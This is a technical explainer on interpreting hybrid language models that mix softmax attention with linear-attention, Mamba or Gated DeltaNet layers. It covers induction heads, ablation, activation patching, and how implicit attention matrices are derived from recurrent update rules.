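# Interpreting Hybrid Language Models That Mix Attention with Linear-Attention or State-Space Layers

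## Attention heads, circuits and induction

Hybrid language models use softmax attention, the standard mechanism of the Transformer, in a few of their layers. These layers keep a record of every earlier piece of the text and weigh all of them at each step. The remaining layers, called recurrent-state layers, compress the past into a state of fixed size that they carry from one step to the next, so long texts take much less computation to process. Jamba, from the Israeli company AI21 Labs, uses Mamba for its recurrent-state layers. MiniMax-01, from the Chinese company MiniMax, uses lightning attention, a form of linear attention, and Qwen3-Next, from Alibaba, uses Gated DeltaNet.

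Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to use a trained network's weights and internal activity to work out what computation it performs. For language models, researchers developed most of the field's concepts on Transformers, relying heavily on the readable table of weights that softmax attention produces. Recurrent-state layers produce no such table, so it is unclear how many of the concepts carry over to hybrids.

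### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer uses the vectors to compute an update for every position and adds it to the vector there.

The Anthropic paper *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself. Each layer's output reaches later layers only through the stream, and information stays there until a layer deletes it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, then turns the logits into probabilities for the next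 token. Because every layer only adds to the stream, the logits are a sum of contributions from the separate components, so researchers can calculate each component's share.

A Transformer layer has two parts. The feed-forward network, or MLP, works on each position separately. The attention block moves information between positions using several attention heads that run in parallel.

### What an attention head computes

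At each position a head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices and so obtains three shorter vectors. The query $q$ encodes what the current token is looking for, the key $k$ encodes what an earlier token can be matched on, and the value $v$ is what passes on when they match. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, slightly simplified, the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is

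$$a_{i,j} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_h})}$$

where $d_h$ is the length of the query and key vectors. This is the softmax function: it makes every score positive and divides by the total, so that the weights sum to one. The head's output at position $i$ is the weighted sum of the values, $\sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j} v_j$, which a fourth matrix maps back into the residual stream.

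Take the three tokens "Anna lost her", and imagine a head that links pronouns to names. Let $d_h$ be 4, and let the query at "her" have dot products of 6, 2 and 0 with the keys of "Anna", "lost" and "her". Dividing by $\sqrt{4}$ gives 3, 1 and 0. Exponentiating gives about 20.1, 2.7 and 1, and dividing by their sum gives weights of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The head therefore adds to the stream at "her" a vector that comes mostly from "Anna". Doing the same at every position, with invented scores for the other two, fills a table:

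| Reading position | Anna | lost | her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| lost | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| her | 0.844 | 0.114 | 0.042 |

This table is the attention pattern. The upper right is empty because a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Researchers say a head "attends to" a token when the pattern has a large weight on that token.

Elhage and colleagues pointed out that an attention head does two separable things. The query and key matrices (the QK circuit) determine where the head looks, and the value and output matrices (the OV circuit) determine what it copies from there and how that changes the prediction. To separate the two, one can run the model once, save all the attention patterns, then run it again with those patterns held fixed. In a Transformer without MLPs, and ignoring normalization, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens.

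A head in a one-layer model that raises the probability of "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise that of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". This happens because where the head attends depends on the current and earlier tokens ("in" and "keep"), while what it predicts depends on the earlier and predicted tokens ("keep" and "mind"). Elhage and colleagues frequently found errors of this kind.

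Attention patterns can also mislead. When nothing matches, some heads put their weight on a default token, often the first one, whose value vector is small, so a large weight moves almost nothing. Elhage and colleagues therefore often displayed patterns with each weight multiplied by the size of the value vector. One head's output can also feed another head's query, key or value, which they call Q-, K- and V-composition, and then neither head's pattern explains the result alone.

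### The induction circuit

K-composition produces the best-known circuit in language models, which performs induction. Induction means completing A B … A with B. Suppose a text contains "Harry Potter" near its start and later reaches "Harry" again, where each name is a single token. A model that never saw the two names together in training can still predict "Potter" by repeating the token that followed "Harry" last time.

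The induction circuit needs two heads in different layers. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the token just before it. At "Potter", it copies "Harry" into the residual stream, so the vector there encodes both the current token and the previous one. In the later layer, at the second "Harry", the induction head forms its query from "Harry". Its key matrix reads the part of the stream where the previous-token head wrote, so the key at "Potter" encodes that the previous token was "Harry". The query matches this key, so the head attends to "Potter", and its OV circuit raises the logit of "Potter".

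An induction head chooses which token to attend to based almost entirely on the token before it, then copies the chosen token. A single ordinary attention layer cannot do this, because its score depends only on the two tokens it compares, and the embedding of "Potter" contains no information about which token preceded it. At best, a one-layer model can look for earlier tokens that often follow "Harry" in general.

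In a comment published with the 2022 study described below, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research tested this account by replacing the heads' computed attention patterns with idealized ones in two-layer models. A pattern that attended only to the previous token recovered 99% of the increase in loss caused by removing the previous-token head. For the induction head, a simple rule (attend to exact matches, otherwise to the first token) recovered about 65%, and letting the rule match two preceding tokens recovered another 10%. The account therefore explains most of what the induction head does but leaves a fair amount unexplained.

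Different mechanisms can also produce the same induction behaviour. There is evidence of another mechanism in GPT-2, where an earlier head finds the previous "Harry" and copies its position. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and uses the result as its query.

### The 2022 evidence on in-context learning

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, turned the description into a test that works on models too large to take apart by hand. They feed the model random tokens in a repeated sequence, so that knowledge of ordinary language cannot help, and call a head an induction head if it shows two properties:

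- Prefix matching: the head attends to the token that came after an earlier copy of the current one. The score is the average attention weight on those positions, over 25 random tokens that repeat four times.
- Copying: the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to. The score runs from −1 to 1.

Both criteria refer to the attended token, so both presuppose an attention pattern.

The study's larger claim was that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it sees more of a text. Olsson and colleagues measured this as the difference in prediction loss between the 50th and the 500th token. Across 34 Transformers, the measure jumped early in training, at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, from under 0.15 nats (units of loss based on the natural logarithm) to about 0.4, and then stayed flat. Induction heads appeared during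 the same period, except in one-layer models, which did not develop them and did not show the jump.

On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, for example, models were much better after the jump at predicting the last fragment of "Dursleys", which repeats an earlier sequence. They were worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because every earlier "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley".

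Induction heads and in-context learning emerge together during training, but this does not show that one causes the other, so Olsson and colleagues tried two interventions. First, they changed the architecture so that each key was a trainable blend of the current token's key and the previous token's key, which lets a single layer do what otherwise takes a two-head circuit. With this change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, and two-layer models acquired it sooner. Second, they removed heads from small trained models. In those without MLPs, almost all of the in-context learning came from induction heads.

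The study stressed that its case was weaker for large models. It did not remove heads from the full-scale models, which had up to 13 billion parameters, and other mechanisms that combine several heads might have formed in the same window. It did show that, in the largest model, some heads that pass the random-token test also do more abstract matching. One attended to the corresponding word across English, French and German sentences.

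Later work has narrowed the claim. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task that a prompt's examples illustrate, and found that function-vector heads drive performance when a model learns a task from a few examples. Some of the apparent conflict arises because "in-context learning" refers to two different measurements. In the three models studied in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), removing function-vector heads impaired learning from examples more than removing induction heads did, while the reverse was true for the token-loss measure that Olsson and colleagues had used.

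### Ablation and transplant

Ablation means removing a component to see what the model can no longer do. The simplest version replaces the component's output with zeros. Others use an average over many inputs or the activation from a different input, since zeros can push a network into a state it never reaches on real text. A good ablation also has a control. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), zeroing all induction heads reduced models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on a synthetic sequence task, while the control, zeroing the same number of randomly chosen other heads, had little effect. A 3-billion-parameter model with its induction heads zeroed lost much of its accuracy but stayed above chance.

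An ablation may remove only part of a head's effect. For their main results, Olsson and colleagues zeroed a head while holding every attention pattern at its original values. This removes the head's effect on what later heads copy but keeps its effect on where they attend. A previous-token head that only supplies keys would therefore seem unnecessary under this procedure, even if later heads depend on it.

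A null result from removing a single head is even harder to interpret. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer Transformer on a small matching task. Removing any single second-layer head except the strongest changed almost nothing, yet several of those heads performed well when they were the only one left in the layer. The strongest head alone reached about 98% accuracy, and so did all the others together without it. The heads were redundant, which could not be seen by removing them one at a time.

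A transplant, also called activation patching or an interchange intervention, replaces a component's activation with the one it produced on another input. In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, copying an activation from one run into another changes the prediction from "Italy" to "France".

Replacing a vector with its counterpart from another run can reveal what the vector carries, whereas ablating it mostly reveals that the model needs it. For example, a context might contain both "Harry Potter" and "Ron Weasley" and end in "Harry". Ablating a vector at the final position might ruin the answer whether the vector held the search term, the answer, or something else the rest of the network needs to function. An experimenter can instead replace the vector with its counterpart from a run that ends in "Ron" and whose context calls him "Ron Granger". If the vector carries the search term,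 the model should look up "Ron" in its own context and answer "Weasley". If it carries the answer that the other run had already found, the model should answer "Granger". The correct answer is still "Potter", and a broken model would be unlikely to produce either of these wrong answers reliably.

The result of a transplant depends on how well the researcher designs the pair of inputs. Ferrando and colleagues also warn that later components sometimes compensate for an intervention, which makes it harder to identify the role of the component under study.

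### Layers that keep no list of earlier tokens

Both methods need only an activation to overwrite, not an attention pattern, so they can be used in recurrent-state layers. The induction circuit, however, depends on "Potter" still having its own key and value when the second "Harry" arrives, no matter how much text lies between them. Softmax attention stores a key and value for every earlier token, and hybrids are designed to avoid this storage. They keep a few softmax layers because, as *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) notes, purely recurrent models are still worse than Transformers at retrieving information from long contexts.

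*Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (2026) describes a hybrid's linear-attention layers as carrying a single fixed-size matrix that each token updates. When "Harry" appears a second time, the contribution of the earlier "Potter" is already mixed with those of every other token, so the layer has no separate key for "Potter" to compare with a query. The layer also never computes a row of attention weights over earlier positions, so the prefix-matching score, which averages such weights, can't be calculated for it.

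## What the recurrent-state layers of Jamba, MiniMax-01 and Qwen3-Next compute

What a fixed-size state retains of "Potter" depends on its update rule, which differs across Jamba, MiniMax-01 and Qwen3-Next. In all three, the layer keeps, shrinks or corrects the old state at each token, adds something computed from the new token, and reads its output from the result. MiniMax-01 has the simplest rule, and the other two are easier to follow as changes to it.

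### Linear attention in MiniMax-01

A linear-attention head computes a query, a key and a value for each token, as a softmax head does, but leaves out the softmax. Softmax applies an exponential to each query-key score separately, so the head needs every earlier key again whenever a new query arrives. Without the exponential, the output at position $t$ is just the sum of $v_j (k_j \cdot q_t)$ over all positions $j$ up to $t$, and the keys and values can be combined before any query arrives. The company's technical report, *MiniMax-01* (2025), gives this as a recurrence, here with $S$ for the state:

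$$S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t^\top q_t$$

$S_t$ is a matrix with one row for each entry of the key and one column for each entry of the value, and it starts at zero. The outer product $k_t v_t^\top$ has the same shape. Adding it to $S$ stores the value by adding it to every row, multiplied by the key entry for that row. The output $o_t$ is the sum of the rows of $S$, weighted by the entries of the query $q_t$.

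Stored values interfere with each other when their keys overlap. Suppose keys have two entries and values have one, so the state is a pair of numbers. Storing the value 1 under the key (1, 0) gives the state (1, 0). Storing 2 under (0.6, 0.8) adds (1.2, 1.6), so the state becomes (2.2, 1.6). A query equal to the first key now returns 2.2 instead of 1, and a query equal to the second returns 0.6 × 2.2 + 0.8 × 1.6 = 2.6 instead of 2. Each read returns the correct value plus 0.6 times the other one, because the two keys have a dot product of 0.6.

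Both reads would have been exact if the keys had been perpendicular. But in two dimensions, at most two keys can be perpendicular to each other, so a third must overlap with at least one of them. *Gated Delta Networks* (Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh, 2024) points out that the dimension of such a state limits how many pairs it can hold without collisions.

MiniMax-01's attention modules have 64 heads with vectors of 128 entries, so the state of one linear-attention layer contains 64 × 128 × 128, or about a million, numbers, regardless of the text's length. In the model's softmax layers, each group of eight heads shares keys and values, so a layer stores 2,048 numbers per token. These stored keys and values take up more space than the linear layer's state after 512 tokens, and reach about two billion numbers at a million tokens.

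The word "lightning" refers to a faster way of doing this arithmetic that gives the same output. A graphics processor is slow at updating $S$ one token at a time, so lightning attention cuts the text into blocks. Within a block it multiplies queries by keys directly, and for everything before the block it uses the accumulated matrix. The layer therefore computes some token-to-token scores, but they are unnormalized and exist only between tokens in the same block.

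The published descriptions are less clear about whether the old state fades. MiniMax's equations contain no decay, but the derivation deliberately omits normalization, an activation function and gating. Yang and colleagues, citing an earlier paper on Lightning Attention, group it with designs whose decay does not depend on the text. The two descriptions are consistent if MiniMax fixed the decay at one, which means no fading. Under either description, the text cannot make the layer clear its state.

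MiniMax tested models made only of lightning layers. They performed about as well as softmax models on most tasks but did worse on "needle in a haystack" tests, in which the model must retrieve a sentence planted in a long text. MiniMax therefore replaced every eighth lightning layer with softmax attention. In its own comparison of 1-billion-parameter models, this hybrid scored 95.7 on the needle test, while hybrids that used sliding-window attention (softmax over only the most recent tokens) in place of the lightning layers scored between 25.7 and 53.9.

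MiniMax also claimed that a lightning layer has a larger memory than a softmax layer, because the lightning state is a matrix while the running output of softmax is a vector. That comparison leaves out the keys and values that softmax rereads at every step, which are why it retrieves so well.

### Mamba in Jamba

Mamba, which Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, introduced, descends from state-space models, a family that engineers use to describe systems that change over time. The layer splits its input vector into $D$ channels, so that each channel holds one number $x_t$ per token. Every channel has its own state $h_t$, a list of $N$ numbers, which it updates as

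$$h_t = \bar{A}_t h_{t-1} + \bar{B}_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

$\bar{A}_t$ determines how much of each old number survives, $\bar{B}_t$ how strongly the new input enters each of the $N$ slots, and $C_t$ how much each slot counts towards the output $y_t$. The first two depend on a step size $\Delta_t$, a positive number:

$$\bar{A}_t = \exp(\Delta_t A), \qquad \bar{B}_t = (\Delta_t A)^{-1}\left(\exp(\Delta_t A) - I\right)\Delta_t B_t$$

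Here $I$ is the identity matrix, and $A$ is a diagonal matrix of negative numbers that stays fixed after training. The layer computes $B_t$, $C_t$ and $\Delta_t$ from the current input. In a single slot with $A = -1$ and $B_t = 1$, a step size $\Delta_t$ of 0.1 keeps 90% of the old state and gives the new input a weight of 0.10. A step size of 3 keeps 5% and gives the new input a weight of 0.95. So the larger the step a token produces, the more of the old state it replaces.

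Gu and Dao call this selection. In earlier state-space models, $\Delta$, $B$ and $C$ were constants, so the layer treated every token alike. Such a layer can copy tokens from a fixed distance back, but it has trouble when the tokens to remember are scattered irregularly among filler. Gu and Dao motivated selection with this harder copying task and with induction.

Mamba's state update corresponds closely to attention. If the states of all $D$ channels are put side by side, they form a matrix, and each token adds to it the outer product of $B_t$ and the vector of inputs $x_t$, scaled by the step size. $B_t$ acts as the key, $x_t$ as the value and $C_t$ as the query. Gu and Dao describe linear attention as a degenerate state-space model. Mamba differs from linear attention in that every slot of every channel can decay at its own rate, and in that its keys are short. $N$ is 16 in the configuration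 that AI21 released for Jamba, compared with 128 entries per head in MiniMax-01.

The state update is one step in a larger block. The layer first widens the input and splits it into two parts. The first part passes through a short convolution, a fixed filter that mixes each channel's value at the current token with its values at the previous few tokens, then through an activation function, and then into the state update. The second part passes through an activation function and multiplies the state update's output elementwise. This gate can shut off a channel's output at one token and let it through at the next without changing the state. A final matrix maps the product back into the residual stream.

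The convolution matters for induction because it lets the layer's output at "Potter" contain a trace of "Harry", much like the blended keys that Olsson and colleagues built into their Transformers.

Many later hybrids use a successor, Mamba-2. Yang and colleagues write its update, leaving out details of parameterization, as linear attention with one extra factor:

$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top$$

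The layer computes $\alpha_t$, a number between 0 and 1, from the current token. This single number replaces the many separate fading rates of the original Mamba. Every stored pair therefore fades by the same proportion, so the layer can't drop one outdated association without also fading the rest.

### Gated DeltaNet in Qwen3-Next

Gated DeltaNet adds a correction to this. Before writing a value under a key, the layer looks up what the state already returns for that key and writes only the difference. Researchers call this the delta rule. The Qwen team's *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) gives the steps for each head, where $\widetilde{S}$ is the state after fading:

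$$\widetilde{S}_{t-1} = \alpha_t S_{t-1}$$

$$e_t = v_t - \widetilde{S}_{t-1}^\top k_t$$

$$S_t = \widetilde{S}_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t e_t^\top, \qquad y_t = S_t^\top q_t$$

The forget gate $\alpha_t$ works as in Mamba-2, and its formula comes from there: the exponential of a negative quantity that depends on the token. The vector $e_t$ is the error, meaning the new value minus what the faded state returns for the new key. The write strength $\beta_t$, also between 0 and 1 and also computed from the token, sets how much of the error the layer corrects. Putting the steps together gives

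$$S_t = \alpha_t (I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top) S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^\top$$

in which the first term erases and the second writes.

If the two values from the earlier example are stored with no fading and full write strength ($\alpha = \beta = 1$), the state after the first write is (1, 0), as before. For the second key, (0.6, 0.8), this state returns 0.6. The value to store is 2, so the error is 1.4, and the layer adds 1.4 × (0.6, 0.8) to reach (1.84, 1.12). The second key now returns 2, and the first returns 1.84. With $\beta = 0.5$ for the second write, the second key would have returned 1.3, halfway between the old 0.6 and the new 2.

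The table adds two rows in which the state halves before the second write ($\alpha = 0.5$). The right answers are 1 and 2.

| Update rule | State after both writes | Returned for (1, 0) | Returned for (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | (2.2, 1.6) | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| With forgetting, as in Mamba-2 | (1.7, 1.6) | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Delta rule | (1.84, 1.12) | 1.84 | 2.0 |
| Delta rule with forgetting, as in Gated DeltaNet | (1.52, 1.36) | 1.52 | 2.0 |

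The delta rule guarantees correct retrieval only for the most recent write, and the older value is wrong in every row. The state (1, 1.75) would return both values exactly, but none of these four rules reaches it, because each can at most fade the old state and add a multiple of the new key, which overlaps with the older key. The delta rule helps most with repeated keys. If a text stores 1 under (1, 0) and later stores 2 under the same key, linear attention returns 3, while the delta rule returns the updated value, 2.

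The delta rule also makes it harder to trace an output back to particular tokens. In linear attention, reading the first key gives 1 × 1 + 0.6 × 2, and each token's weight depends only on its own key and the query. Under the delta rule, the same read gives 0.64 × 1 + 0.6 × 2, because the second write reduces the first token's weight from 1 to 0.64. This reduction matters when one unrolls the update into a token-to-token table.

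Gated DeltaNet computes the query, key and value for this recurrence with a linear map, a short convolution and an activation function, then scales queries and keys to length one. It computes the gates $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ directly from the current token's vector, without the convolution. Another gate multiplies the output, as in Mamba. Qwen's 2026 version bounds this output gate between 0 and 1, unlike the original design by Yang and colleagues.

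Yang and colleagues compared the update rules in 1.3-billion-parameter models that they trained on identical data. The easiest retrieval test was to find a passkey hidden in 8,000 tokens of repetitive filler. The delta rule alone scored 98.8%, Mamba-2 30.4% and Gated DeltaNet 91.8%, so decay hurts recall when there is little to remember. When the task was to find a number in 4,000 tokens of real essays, the delta rule alone scored 18.6%, Mamba-2 56.2% and Gated DeltaNet 92.2%, since a layer that cannot clear its state fills it with irrelevant material.

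On six retrieval tasks built from real documents, Gated DeltaNet's lead over Mamba-2 nearly vanished. It averaged 30.6%, against 29.8% for Mamba-2 and 37.0% for a Transformer. Yang and colleagues attribute the narrow gap to repetition errors, which are common in small models without instruction training. They may be right, but the synthetic tests clearly overstate the practical advantage of Gated DeltaNet's update rule at this size.

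### Where the softmax layers sit

| Model | Layers | Recurrent-state layers | Softmax layers | Position of the softmax layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamba (2024) | 32 | 28 Mamba | 4 | 5, 13, 21, 29 |
| MiniMax-01 (2025) | 80 | 70 lightning attention | 10 | 8, 16, … 80 |
| Qwen3-Next (2025) | 48 | 36 Gated DeltaNet | 12 | 4, 8, … 48 |

In *Jamba*, Lieber, Lenz and colleagues (2024) describe a model with four blocks of eight layers, each containing one attention layer and seven Mamba layers. They chose this ratio because it needed the least computation among the variants that performed best in preliminary tests. AI21's configuration file puts the attention layer fifth in each block. With a context of 256,000 tokens, Jamba's stored keys and values take 4 gigabytes, compared with 32 for Mixtral, a Transformer with a similar number of parameters. *Jamba-1.5* (2024) scaled the same design up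 to 398 billion parameters, of which 94 billion are active for any one token.

Qwen3-Next has 48 layers, according to the model description reposted as LM Studio's *myvio/qwen3-next-80b*, and every fourth layer uses full attention, according to the configuration code quoted in BestHub's *Qwen3-Next Unveiled*. These full-attention layers use gated attention, which is softmax attention with a gate on its output.

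MiniMax-01 and Qwen3-Next end with a softmax attention layer, while Jamba has three Mamba layers after its last attention layer. Those Mamba layers can mix what the attention layer retrieves with their own states.

The models also differ in how their softmax layers get information about token order. MiniMax-01 applies positional encoding to half of the dimensions of each softmax head. Jamba has no positional encoding, because Lieber and colleagues found that the Mamba layers made it unnecessary. Its attention heads can get token order only from what the Mamba layers have written into the residual stream, so a previous-token head in Jamba could not attend by position alone, as one in a Transformer can. The Qwen team also tried removing positional encoding and saw little difference in pretraining, but after post-training the version without it failed to stop generating text much more often,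 and they kept the encoding.

All three are sequential hybrids, in which each layer is of one kind and the kinds alternate up the stack. A parallel hybrid, such as NVIDIA's Hymba or the Technology Innovation Institute's Falcon-H1, puts both mechanisms into the same layer and adds or joins their outputs. In a sequential hybrid, the softmax layer reads a residual stream to which the recurrent-state layers below have already added, so those layers can help to form its queries and keys, just as one attention head can feed another by Q- or K-composition. In a parallel hybrid, the two halves of a layer read the same input, and neither can use the other's output before the next layer. Removing the recurrent half of a layer therefore leaves the attention half's input intact, so it is a cleaner test than removing a whole layer that others depend on.

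### What the developers did next

Alibaba kept combining Gated DeltaNet with gated attention in all the Qwen models from 3.5 through 3.8, according to LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026). LMSYS describes Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which Alibaba released in August 2026, as an early preview of Qwen4.

To support the choice, the Qwen team compared three 28-layer models that differ in their attention layers. Averaged over nine benchmarks, the Gated DeltaNet hybrid scored 53.8, a hybrid with sliding-window attention 51.2, and a model with full attention throughout 49.9. The team cautions that the comparison does not show which component causes each improvement. The models were also trained on only 480 billion tokens, and none of the benchmarks mainly tests long contexts.

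Late in pretraining, the Qwen3.8-Flash-Next team replaced full softmax attention in every fourth layer with Qwen Sparse Attention. A small scoring module, the indexer, rates blocks of consecutive tokens for each query, and softmax attention runs only over the highest-rated blocks. The team first trained the indexer to imitate the full layer's attention weights, then trained the whole model with it. These layers still have an attention pattern, but a zero in it can mean either that the head gave the token almost no weight or that the indexer dropped the token before the head could score it.

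MiniMax, by contrast, moved away from lightning attention. *MiniMax-M1*, its June 2025 report on its reasoning model, still has lightning attention in the title. M2 followed in October with 62 layers, and Raschka notes in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* that it uses full attention. SemiAnalysis lists the same 62-layer base for the later M2.5 and M2.7.

Haohai Sun, who led M2's pretraining, explained the decision in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, which MiniMax (2025) also published on Hugging Face on 30 October. He gave several reasons:

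- Evaluation. When MiniMax built its first hybrid, the usual benchmarks showed it level with full attention. At larger scale it had "clear deficits in complex, multi-hop reasoning tasks", that is, questions whose answer takes several linked steps. The team built a substitute measure for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match, but did not know whether the match would hold at a still larger scale.
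- Numerical precision. Linear attention is much more sensitive to low-precision arithmetic, and M1 ran into serious trouble of this kind during reinforcement learning.
- Infrastructure. Software for linear attention was less mature, and standard ways of speeding up a deployed model, such as reusing the stored state of an earlier conversation, needed new solutions.

Sun wrote that the company was still working on the approach, that the engineering problems seemed solvable, and that the benefits would grow as contexts lengthen. His post gives no scores for the multi-hop deficit, so outsiders can't judge its size or tell whether it came from lightning attention in particular or from having only one softmax layer in eight. The deficit matters for interpreting the Qwen team's comparison, because MiniMax also had benchmark parity in small models before the deficit appeared. However, Alibaba has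 shipped several generations of its hybrid at full scale, with twice the share of softmax layers and a more elaborate update rule.

The post also reports that MiniMax tried to convert a full-attention model to sliding-window attention by continuing its pretraining, and that performance on long contexts dropped noticeably. Sun attributed this to induction heads and retrieval heads, which fetch information from far back in the text, forming early in pretraining and hardly changing afterward. Olsson and colleagues also found that induction heads appear early and abruptly, but Sun published no data to support the explanation. Qwen's later conversion succeeded at the same stage of training, probably because its sparse layers can still reach any part of the text and learned from the full layers' own weights which parts to keep.

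MiniMax's next generation, M3, uses sparse attention too. Its weights came out on 12 June 2026, according to Modular's *Day Zero* (2026). MiniMax describes a filter that chooses blocks of keys and values before attention runs, and claims that at a million tokens M3 needs a twentieth of its predecessor's computation per token. MiniMax mentions no recurrent-state layers in the announcement. It therefore no longer builds on the design of MiniMax-01, though that model is still useful to study.

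Other developers have since adopted hybrids. NVIDIA's Nemotron-H and IBM's Granite 4.0-H both consist mostly of Mamba-2 layers, with a few softmax attention layers. Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear uses a modified Gated DeltaNet, and the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo Hybrid uses the original. All four are sequential and have public weights, so researchers can run experiments on their internal activations.

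It is not publicly known whether the flagship models of OpenAI, Google or Anthropic use recurrent-state layers. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's architecture in its 2023 technical report. Its open-weight gpt-oss models of 2025 alternate full attention with attention over a local window and have no recurrent-state layers, but its commercial models may differ. Google describes its Gemini models as mixture-of-experts Transformers (models in which each token uses only some of the feed-forward networks) but does not list their layers. Anthropic's system cards do not describe Claude's layers.

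## Whether a recurrent-state layer has an attention pattern

Researchers can derive a table of token-to-token weights from a recurrent-state layer's update rule, although the layer does not compute this table itself. Each output is a sum of contributions from the current and earlier tokens, and the number that multiplies each contribution acts as an attention weight. The table is called the implicit attention matrix. If researchers could read it like a softmax pattern, many existing interpretability methods would carry over to hybrids, including the prefix-matching score for induction heads.

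### Deriving the matrix from the update

In linear attention, the output at position $t$ is a sum of $v_j (k_j \cdot q_t)$ over all positions $j$ up to $t$, so the attention matrix has entries $a_{t,j} = q_t \cdot k_j$, the weight of token $j$ at position $t$. An older form, which *FG$^2$-GDN* (2026) presents alongside the modern one, also divides each score by the sum of the scores, so its weights sum to one.

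In Mamba-2 the state fades by a factor $\alpha_t$ before each write. After three tokens it is $\alpha_3\alpha_2 k_1 v_1^\top + \alpha_3 k_2 v_2^\top + k_3 v_3^\top$, and in general

$$a_{t,j} = \Big(\prod_{m=j+1}^{t} \alpha_m\Big)\,(q_t \cdot k_j)$$

A token's weight is its match with the query, multiplied by the fading factor of every token after it. *Stateful Token Reduction for Long-Video Hybrid VLMs* (2026) gives the same form in state-space notation, where a step size also scales each token's contribution to the state.

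Gated DeltaNet multiplies the old state by a matrix instead of a single number. Calling that matrix $M_m = \alpha_m (I - \beta_m k_m k_m^\top)$, the same substitution gives

$$a_{t,j} = \beta_j\, q_t^\top M_t M_{t-1} \cdots M_{j+1}\, k_j$$

Each later token fades the stored key and also removes some or all of the part that points along its own key.

### Removing one token

In the earlier storage example, an early token stores the value 1 under the key (1, 0) and a late token stores 2 under (0.6, 0.8). Suppose a later token then reads the state with a query equal to the early key, leaving aside anything that token writes.

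| Update rule | Weight of early token | Weight of late token | Value read | Drop in the value read if the late token is deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | 1 | 0.6 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| With forgetting ($\alpha = 0.5$) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Delta rule | 0.64 | 0.6 | 1.84 | 0.84 |
| Delta rule with forgetting | 0.32 | 0.6 | 1.52 | 0.52 |

In every row, the matrix gives the late token's contribution as 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Deleting that token lowers the result by 1.2 only in linear attention. Under the other rules, deletion also restores the early token's weight to 1, because the late token had reduced it. A researcher who instead sets the 0.6 to zero and keeps the 0.64 gets 0.64, which the layer would never return, since its result is 1.84 with the late token in the text and 1 without it.

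Softmax weights also depend on each other. In the "Anna lost her" example, deleting "lost" raises the weight of "Anna" from 0.844 to 0.953 and that of "her" from 0.042 to 0.047, but both grow by the same factor. Under the delta rule, a later token's effect on an earlier token's weight depends on the earlier token's key. The weight doesn't change if the two tokens' keys are perpendicular, and it drops to zero if the keys are identical and the later token writes at full strength.

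Experimenters can avoid the problem by replacing a recurrent layer's whole memory instead of cutting single edges. Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026) do this in *The Key Handoff*, using the memory that the same model produced on a matched prompt.

### One matrix per channel in Mamba

Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, unrolled the original Mamba update, which Jamba uses. A product of exponentials is the exponential of a sum, so for one channel with $N$ slots the weight is

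$$a_{t,j} = \sum_{n=1}^{N} C_t[n]\; \exp\Big(A[n] \sum_{m=j+1}^{t} \Delta_m\Big)\; \Delta_j B_j[n]$$

The exponential between the query $C_t$ and the key $\Delta_j B_j$ has no counterpart in softmax attention. It depends on the step sizes of all the tokens between $j$ and $t$, so the weight between the same two tokens can be large in one passage and almost zero in another.

The weight also varies between channels. If the step sizes between two tokens add up to 3, a slot with $A = -1$ keeps 5% of what the earlier token wrote, while a slot with $A = -0.1$ keeps 74%. Ali and colleagues point out that a small image-classifying Mamba has 384 channels, while a comparable Transformer has 3 heads. If each slot counts separately, a Mamba layer has about three orders of magnitude more matrices than a softmax layer. Mamba-2 is easier to inspect because groups of channels share fading rates, which again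 gives one matrix per head.

| Layer | Matrices | Weights below zero | Rows sum to one | What sets the weight of token $j$ at position $t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention | one per head | no | yes | query-key match, relative to the other keys |
| Linear attention, no division | one per head | yes, unless an activation function prevents it | no | query-key match |
| Mamba-2 | one per head | yes | no | match, times the fading by every later token |
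| Gated DeltaNet | one per head | yes | no | match, after fading and erasure by every later token |
| Mamba | one per channel | yes | no | sum over slots, each with its own fading |

The delta rule can produce a negative weight even when every query and key entry is positive or zero. In the storage example, the query (0, 1) has no overlap with the early key, yet the early token's weight is −0.48, because the late token's correction made the stored key's overlap with the query negative. In a softmax pattern, a weight near zero means the head ignored the token, but weights are never negative, so none of them indicates that the head subtracted a token.

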